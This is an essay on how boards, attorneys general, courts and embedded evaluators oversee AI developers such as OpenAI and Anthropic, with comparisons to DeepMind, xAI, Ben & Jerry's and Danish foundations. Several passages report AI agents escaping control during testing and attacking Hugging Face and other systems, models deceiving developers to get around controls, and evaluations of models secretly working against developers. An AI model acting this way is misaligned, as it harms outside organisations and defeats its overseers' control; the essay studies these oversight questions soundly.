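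A board can fail because of its appointments before it starts work. Google closed its AI ethics council a week after announcing it, following protests over two members. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest letting a separate formation committee choose the first members and the board choose later ones. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and disagreement with the member's decisions should never count as a reason.

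An ethics board inside a company can hardly make its decisions legally binding. An external board can do so by contract, but a company that defies it will usually owe damages at worst. Members can also publish their objections or resign. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, which puts it in a stronger position than any of these advisory boards.

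Voting rules can decide the result. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high required majority favours inaction, but inaction can either block a launch or let it proceed. If a committee of five needs three votes to approve a release, a two-two split stops it, but if the committee needs three votes to veto the release, the same split lets it go ahead. Requiring approval is safer. Approval should need a majority of all members but not unanimity, which produced poorer decisions than majority rule in one experiment that Esser cites.

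### A disputed release in 48 hours

Suppose a five-member committee has the SSC's power to approve releases and may consider only the mission. At 9:00 on Friday the chief executive asks it to approve a public launch at 9:00 on Sunday, because a rival will probably launch on Monday. An outside tester had got past the model's safeguards in 12 of 50 attempts. Engineers fixed the weakness on Thursday, and the tester then succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts. The company's head of testing thinks this isn't enough evidence.

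In the spring the committee wrote a rule for public launches. After a repair like this one, an outside tester must make 200 attempts, and no more than four may succeed. The committee chose this rule to catch safeguards that fail 5% of the time. Managers point out that one success in 50 attempts is the same rate as four in 200. But if each attempt is independent, a safeguard that fails 5% of the time would pass a 50-attempt test that allows one success about 28% of the time, and would pass the 200-attempt test about 3% of the time.

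Meta's Oversight Board normally requires two days' notice for a remote meeting. That much notice would use up all the time available here, so the committee needs an emergency rule that lets the chair call a meeting at once.

| Time | Agenda |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 9:00 | The chair circulates the request and the tester's unedited report. One member, who owns shares in a supplier, steps aside. |
| Friday 11:00 | On a one-hour call, the outside tester and the head of testing speak before the chief executive. The committee orders 150 more attempts. |
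| Friday 13:00 | Each member privately writes down a provisional view and what would change it. |
| Saturday 12:00 | The assigned dissenter circulates two pages against the view that most members hold. |
| Saturday 22:00 | The tester reports the new results. |
| Sunday 7:00 | The members meet with their lawyer but without executives, and the chair speaks last. |
| Sunday 8:15 | They vote, and the chair phones the chief executive. |

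The members work through five questions:

- Does the model meet the rule, and if not, what has changed since spring apart from the deadline?
- What could an attacker do with this weakness, and would withdrawing the model undo the harm?
- Have we heard from the people who disagree without their managers listening?
- How would launching before the rival make the public safer?
- Is there a smaller step that would bring most of the benefit?

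Seven of the 150 new attempts succeed, which makes eight in 200. Two members want to launch because 4% is below 5%. The other two reply that a safeguard with a true failure rate of 5% would do this well about a third of the time. They suggest first giving the model to 30 security firms the company has checked, which could use it to repair networks.

| Motion | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
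| Launch to the public on Sunday | 2 | 2 | Fails, as it needs three votes |
| Give access to the 30 firms, and launch publicly once the safeguards pass the full test | 3 | 1 | Passes |

The chair writes the record the same morning:

> We received the request at 9:00 on Friday and voted at 8:15 on Sunday. Four members voted, and one stepped aside because of shares in a supplier. Our rule allows at most four successes in 200 attempts, and the tester had eight. We know of no reason to change the rule except the deadline, so we did not approve a public launch. We approved access for 30 firms because they can repair networks with the model, and the company can cut them off within an hour. One member voted against this because a firm's password could leak. We did not consider revenue. We will meet again on Friday to review a new set of 200 attempts.

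The process takes up four people's weekend and may cost the company a week of sales. If six attempts succeed next Friday, the committee should compare that number with four, even though managers will probably describe it as an improvement on eight.

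## Regulators, courts and auditors as checks on the board

A board can write good rules for itself and then ignore them. Shareholders complain when an ordinary company's directors neglect their duty and lose them money, but most of the people who lose out when directors neglect a mission to benefit humanity have no connection to the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

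An attorney general has more power over a charity's directors than anyone else outside the company. The attorney general can demand documents and ask a judge to make the directors fulfill their duties, repay misused money or, in a serious case, step down.

| Who can act | What they can demand | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State attorneys general | Documents and court orders; from OpenAI, also reports and meetings | They have to learn of the problem first |
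| Shareholders | Some company records, and a lawsuit if they own enough stock | Most want higher profits |
| Donors | Usually only what the terms of their gift promised them | Few gifts come with such terms |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, and orders against deceiving consumers | It protects consumers, not a company's mission |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever access the company has agreed to | They can publish findings but can't order anything |

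A spokesperson for Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said that intervention by attorneys general in a company's founding documents "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

The restructuring agreements give the attorneys general some continuing rights, which Not For Private Gain summarises. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Leaders of the company and the Foundation must meet the attorney general's office regularly. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or weaker Class N rights. California also gets notice before either organisation moves its headquarters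 out of the state, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

The notice requirement in paragraph 19 protects OpenAI's structure more than it protects the public from a dangerous model. It requires OpenAI to give California three weeks' notice of an office move, but no notice before releasing a model with Critical cyber capabilities.

Regular meetings could fill this gap if they were frequent enough. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reported that the two offices would monitor OpenAI every quarter. About eight weeks passed between the first signs of trouble in May 2026 and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the episode could have fallen between two quarterly meetings. Jennings told the station that she expected the safety expert on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to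 report any issues immediately, which would help only if managers had told the expert about them.

The right to hire experts is probably the most useful of the four. For the restructuring, Delaware used lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis. They could judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, but not whether a test environment would contain a model. Three security engineers working full time for a month at $500 an hour would cost the Foundation about $240,000. The engineers would still need access to the company's systems, which California could get only with OpenAI's consent or a court's help.

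### The first annual report

The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published nothing by September, according to Not For Private Gain, and there was still no sign of a report in early December. OpenAI could fairly argue that a report on a full year takes some weeks to write, but readers still have no official account of what the SSC did about that year's attack on Hugging Face.

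OpenAI has to report progress towards its mission, but it could do so with forty pages on medical research and free access to ChatGPT. Ebrahim points out in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that the board decides what to disclose about the company's benefits and harms. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover how the Safety and Security Committee responded to each safety incident and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The attorneys general could use their meetings to settle a list of such questions for the company to answer every year. A fixed list would also make it harder for the company to drop an embarrassing question.

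### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Both may be right, since the state's complaint mentions more than one subpoena.

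The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges attacks on databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

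The public learned that number because a state official could demand answers. The state complains that it otherwise got little, mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri is right that other labs share the problem, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems. But his reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI deceived people about its own tests.

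That charge comes under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law can give some force to a voluntary promise. Even if no one required OpenAI to promise constant monitoring, the state can call the promise deceptive if OpenAI made it and broke it. Companies might respond by promising less, and a safety framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" would be hard to sue over.

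The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. California courts have sometimes applied this idea very broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that made former lead-paint manufacturers pay to deal with old paint in people's homes, but in 2021 a trial judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. The known victims of OpenAI's testing are a modest number of organisations, so the claim depends heavily on whether a court will count the risk to everyone else.

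The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The judge would have to decide how to count violations. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants $400,000 together. If a misleading statement counted once for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion.

The court orders California is seeking could matter more than the money. The state wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order to stop certain tests would bind management whether or not the SSC had objected. No court had ruled on the claims as of the November reports.

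Attorney General Bonta's lawyers cite unfair competition and nuisance law, not charity law, on the first page of the complaint. They may have thought it easier to prove what OpenAI told the public than what its directors considered when making a decision. Suing the Foundation is still awkward, because any penalty it pays would come out of charitable funds, which the attorney general is supposed to protect.

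### Other government inquiries

OpenAI faces several other state and federal inquiries, though most concern ChatGPT's users. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company about advertising, health data, children and chatbots that flatter their users, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Eight states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reported. Arizona makes the argument most relevant to the board, that the company let commercial priorities displace its original public purpose.

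On the same day, the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Anthropic was never a charity and has no agreement like OpenAI's with the attorneys general, so much of officials' power over it comes from ordinary consumer law. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

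Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and its Attorney General's complaint seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. A company pays penalties with its owners' money, and a charity owns about a quarter of OpenAI. A penalty against Altman would fall on the person who made the decisions, but it is much harder to win because the state has to connect him to the harm.

Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to make them suspend further AI development, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. Private plaintiffs usually must first show that they have a right to sue, a difficulty Elon Musk also faced.

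### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars. He sued in federal court in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, then used it to build a business for private gain.

American law gives donors little power over a gift once they have made it. If you give a clinic $1,000 and it buys paintings for the director's office, you generally can't sue, but the attorney general can. If every donor could sue, a large charity might face thousands of lawsuits from people with different ideas about its purpose. A donor has a better case if the gift came with binding terms, and Musk argued that early emails and public statements amounted to such terms.

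In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She thought it was a toss-up whether Musk could prove that his gifts carried an enforceable promise, but she offered an early trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the attorneys general challenged the plan in court papers to protect the public interest, not to stop it as Musk wanted. They then negotiated their own terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring about six months before the trial began in spring 2026.

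Musk's lawsuit didn't undo the restructuring. When California sued in November 2026, the defendants were still the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and Altman was still chief executive. Musk had been present at the founding, could quote emails from the time and could afford any lawyer he wanted. Without those advantages, someone who gave OpenAI $100 in 2016 would have no realistic chance of undoing the restructuring in court.

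A good reason to be wary of letting donors enforce a charity's promises is that a donor, unlike an attorney general, may own a competing business. Musk owns a rival AI company, so a judgment that crippled OpenAI could have made him richer even if it did nothing for the mission.

The public learned more about OpenAI's board from Musk's lawsuit than from the attorneys general. Zico Kolter's account of two delayed models came from the trial, and so did much of what is known about directors' business interests. The attorneys general may have known all of this already, but they had not made it public. Existing California law offers a possible compromise. It lets the attorney general authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf under the office's supervision. A relator could question directors under oath, while the state could stop the case from becoming a commercial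 attack.

### From fines to promises

Lawsuits are slow. Musk's took about 20 months to reach trial, and at that pace California's would go to trial in the summer of 2028. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but a rule that applies before anything goes wrong would be better.

| Check | Who is covered | Start | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
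| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, also above $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | September 2026 | None |
| Pledges to host evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Pledged September 2026; OpenAI's first phase began in November | None |

California's SB 53 requires all developers it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty would be about 15 minutes' revenue for OpenAI, which should take in around $35 billion in 2026. A violation would still be embarrassing, and it could expose directors to a lawsuit under the Caremark duty.

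The act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the act exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

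New York's act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. These deadlines, like OpenAI's own for publishing incidents, give managers a reason to tell the board first.

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to reports that month by the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so that provision required little change from them. A signatory that breaks its commitments risks bad publicity and the president's anger, though the second risk depends a good deal on who is president and his mood at the time.

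Voluntary promises can still have some effect. When OpenAI let in outside assessors in November, it said this supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz gives the company more credit because no one was forcing it to do anything.

### Evaluators inside the company

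An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's first phase and its choice of organisations, but argues that this phase falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI provides "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, chosen to suit each assessment. Unlike an employee, an evaluator with a list of approved resources may have to ask before following a strange result into a part of the company nobody had planned to examine.

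The four organisations have different jobs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor, though it will also publish findings.

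Apollo Research has the assignment most like an audit. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- training did not reward it;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

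The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably keeps gossip out of published findings, but it also lets OpenAI block Apollo from publishing a true account when there is no other evidence for it.

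The four organisations' findings would do the most good if the SSC also received them in full, because it can act on them and OpenAI's secrets don't need to be withheld from it.

### Secrecy, expertise and politics

Attorneys general have some good reasons to meet OpenAI in private. Executives speak more freely, and nobody should publish a security weakness before engineers have fixed it. But the public can't tell whether an official asks hard questions every quarter or just makes social visits. Officials could publish the date and subjects of each meeting three months later, along with the number of requests the company refused. If they had done so, California's complaint about stonewalling would have been less surprising.

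Lawyers in a state office can also get technical facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model in the July attack as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, so an official who relied on this account might demand a stricter launch procedure without addressing the dangerous tests. States could share a small group of specialists so that each office doesn't have to compete with AI companies to hire its own. OpenAI wants Congress to make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models and set up a system of independent assessors.

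Attorneys general in most states are elected, and California has an unusually large financial interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta had counted OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he won in 2025. He still sued the company, which is decent evidence that the state's financial interest doesn't control his office.

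An elected official can also be too eager to sue a famous company. Of the eight states that sued in October, seven have Republican attorneys general and one, Arizona, has a Democrat, so the complaints at least don't all come from one party. Splitting oversight of OpenAI between California and Delaware gives some protection against weak oversight, because OpenAI would have to win over both states. The federal government would have a worse conflict of interest if it accepted the 5% stake OpenAI has proposed, since its regulators could then lower the value of its own shares.

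### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to report favorably on it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors chosen and paid by an AI developer have much the same incentive, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model is deceiving its developer.

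OpenAI's announcement lists rules for its embedded assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on waiting periods. These rules may stop an assessor from writing a lenient report and taking a job at the company soon afterwards, but OpenAI still chooses who returns for the second phase.

California could avoid that problem without a new law, because under the memorandum its attorney general picks the expert and the Foundation only pays. An engineer hired this way would look to the attorney general's office for future work. Anthropic has signed no similar agreement, but it could pay into a fund and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the auditor. The trustees hold no shares in the company, and they could use the technical help.

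## How similar safeguards have fared at other companies

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have had their present powers for only about a year. Other companies have had mission guardians, bodies with power over a company to protect its mission, for much longer. Google and Unilever each bought a company whose founders wanted such protection, and both acquirers kept or regained control. Danish foundations have been far better at keeping their power, some for more than a century.

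### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed to create one. According to the Oxford Martin School, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said this promise was a strong reason for choosing Google, and he believed that Google's offer was not the best on money alone. He had not seen the details of the negotiations, but if he was right, the founders accepted a lower price in exchange for a safeguard. Google never told the public who sat on the board or what it could decide.

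DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win legal independence. Among other ideas, they proposed a structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build (Wall Street Journal, May 2021, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). According to The Verge Today, Google answered that the idea made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind, told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

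Google won because it owned all the shares and paid the bills. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent forgave about £1.1 billion of debt that year. The founders' position was strongest before the sale, when other buyers were interested, and they could have asked then for a contract specifying who appointed the ethics board and what it could stop. By 2021 they could do little except threaten to leave, and if they left, Google would have kept the models and computers.

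In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). An engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said reporting lines had been moving away from him for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. That may be true, but Google can withdraw this autonomy at any time.

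### xAI's benefit-corporation status

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which is similar to a public benefit corporation in Delaware. Its stated purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. Nevada law required an outside assessment every year and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

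By 9 May 2024 xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status, while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court over OpenAI's mission. Hardly anyone noticed, and a year later Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, eventually found the change in company records. According to a short Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report, xAI never published the impact reports expected of benefit corporations. In spring 2025 Fan and Nguyen still listed xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose structure grew out of concern about AI safety.

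xAI's change of legal status involved no public conflict. No separate body had a vote on that status, so the owners who had accepted the duty could also end it. The case shows that a legal form does little to protect a mission without a mission guardian, but it doesn't test how well a guardian works. The same step would be harder for OpenAI Group, because the Foundation must approve any change to the Group's stated mission.

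### Ben & Jerry's

In April 2000 the board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its left-wing activism, accepted an offer from the consumer-goods group Unilever that valued the company at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, would have preferred to stay independent. The merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and let its members choose their own successors. Two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement (Food Online, 2000). Unilever also promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for this in writing, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing by one side in the later dispute.

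This was far more than DeepMind's founders obtained, and for two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the independent board decided to end ice cream sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and not to renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever, whose shares fell 8% in a week, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The boycott probably explains only part of that fall, since Unilever also warned investors that week that rising costs would squeeze its margins. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The independent board sued and later settled, but the licensee kept the rights.

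Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, conclude that the directors harmed investors and brought about the outcome they had tried to prevent. That fairly describes the Israeli dispute, but Unilever could overrule the directors mainly because it controlled the company's commercial contracts. The directors' authority over the mission did not extend to the licence. A board with a vote on the licence would have been harder to overrule.

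In a second lawsuit, begun in November 2024, the independent directors accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza. They later added that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

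Around the same time, new nine-year term limits, which counted years already served, disqualified three of the independent board's eight directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six had gone, and the two who remained had ties to the owners (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). The departing directors called this a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The merger agreement restricted the removal of directors, but the owners relied on rules about who was eligible to serve. A similar agreement should restrict changes to eligibility rules as well as removals.

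The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on the company for money, joined the lawsuit against Magnum after Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum replied that it was committed to continuing the funding, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026. He ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the foundation nor the "Class I" independent directors a right to sue on the company's behalf. That ruling doesn't settle whether Unilever censored anyone. He let claims about corporate control and unpaid money proceed. Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (2026) reports that five days later the company named three new independent directors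 and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen called the appointments improper, and a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

Magnum then countersued, accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, partly by directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers say this is part of a campaign to intimidate her, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Mittal is separately suing Unilever for defamation. *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 28 October a federal judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss those claims but was inclined to move the case to New York. No court has decided whether either side's accusations are true. An agreed way for the owner to remove bad directors, like the override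 on Anthropic's trust, might have avoided some of this fight.

The owners have won most of the dispute so far, but Ben & Jerry's has not given up activism. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), its spokesperson pointed to recent positions on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting by mail. A company can keep many of its public positions after the people charged with protecting its mission lose power, but its owner then decides which ones are too expensive. Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that in October the founders were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and make employees its owners, and that Magnum answered that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale.

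### Danish companies controlled by foundations

Gioino writes that only three companies have ever had guardians who could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. That count leaves out Denmark, where founders have often given a foundation a controlling stake in their company. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners, and a government agency supervises it. It is usually meant to look after the company and give money to good causes.

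The evidence mostly contradicts economists' earlier expectation that foundation-owned companies would do badly because nobody at the foundation gets rich if the company prospers. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, found that foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest performed about as well as the others from 1982 to 1992. A widely quoted estimate from his research group puts a foundation-owned company's chance of lasting 40 years at 60%, compared with 10% for other companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies also borrow less and replace their managers less often.

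Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another, using data on 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. This is a reason to worry about the OpenAI Foundation, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board, though the study doesn't prove that distance caused the better results.

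In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting power to change Novo Nordisk's board. The foundation holds about 28% of the company's capital but 77% of the votes, through special shares that its own statutes forbid it to sell. Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and its shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly took customers. The company's board wanted to add a few directors and keep the existing ones, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the company announced that its chair and six other independent directors would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected replacements, including the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who now led both boards.

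The Novo Nordisk Foundation won within 24 days because nobody could outvote it, and Novo Nordisk kept operating normally. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had clear legal authority in 2023, but it could not keep the company's staff. The comparison is limited because the foundation was demanding a faster response to a competitor, as did most investors. Its victory shows that a foundation can replace a board, but not that it would do so to make a company earn less.

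### How selection bias affects the figures

The survival figures probably exaggerate what foundations achieve. Founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail, and many donated companies were already decades old, past the age when most failures occur. If every company had an 8% chance of failing in each of its first 20 years and a 1.5% chance in each later year, a new company would have a 14% chance of lasting 40 years. A company that a foundation received at age 20 would have a 55% chance of lasting another 40, even if the foundation had no effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of the same age, but they can't easily measure how healthy a company looked to the founder who gave it away.

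Survival rates also depend on how a study defines survival. If it counts a takeover as the end of a company, a foundation that is not allowed to sell its shares will seem to keep companies alive, although a company that is sold may do well under its new owner. A researcher who starts from a list of today's foundations will also miss any that disappeared when their only company went bankrupt.

A sample of famous disputes will make guardians look weaker than they are, the opposite of the bias in a sample of old Danish companies. People study Ben & Jerry's because its directors and owners ended up in court. If a parent company quietly drops a plan because independent directors object, the case is unlikely to be studied.

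### Four features compared

| Guardian | Control of appointments | Independent income | Clear mandate | Ability to survive a sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google executives held most seats under the 2021 plan | None | Never published | Created by the sale, but Google controlled it |
| xAI | No guardian | None | Very broad | No sale needed; the owners dropped the status |
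| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Its own members, until the owners changed the eligibility rules | None; the related charity relied on the company | Social mission, with disputed limits | Kept its powers for two decades, then lost most of its members around the spin-off |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Its own board elects most of the company's directors | Dividends and a large investment portfolio | Support the company and fund good causes | Its statutes forbid selling the controlling shares |
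| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board appoints all the company's directors | Has wealth, but nearly all of it in OpenAI shares | Mission only, on safety issues that nobody has defined | Must approve a sale in writing |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose their successors and elect four of seven directors | No claim on the company's profits | Balance stockholders and the public | Gets notice of some major changes but has no veto |

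Control of appointments seems to matter most, but it has to include control of the eligibility rules. The Ben & Jerry's directors chose their own successors for years, but that did not help once the owners could disqualify directors. Funding seems to be the next most important factor. DeepMind's founders asked for independence from the company that covered their losses, and the Ben & Jerry's charity lost its funding during a dispute with the company that provided it.

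A clear mandate gives a board limited protection. The Ben & Jerry's board had a fairly clear one, but Unilever, the company's owner, disagreed about whether the mission covered a particular licence, and Unilever's interpretation prevailed. The OpenAI Foundation could face the same dispute over what counts as a safety issue.

The Danish approach is the most reliable protection against a sale, because a foundation barred from selling its controlling shares can't accept even a high offer. The OpenAI Foundation may give up its Class N shares if its own board agrees. Anthropic's trust offers weaker protection, since the founders and employees together can end its powers.

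### Where an AI developer differs

A fast-growing AI developer needs far more outside money than a mature brewer or drug company. Foundations have found ways to meet moderate needs. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation had its charter changed to let it hold as little as a quarter of the brewer's capital, provided it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg then sold new shares to help pay for a large acquisition. OpenAI and Anthropic have separated votes from capital in much the same way. But Carlsberg was profitable and needed the money for one purchase, while OpenAI has to raise money from its investors repeatedly. Anthropic has cash from its listing, which puts it closer to Carlsberg's position for a year or two.

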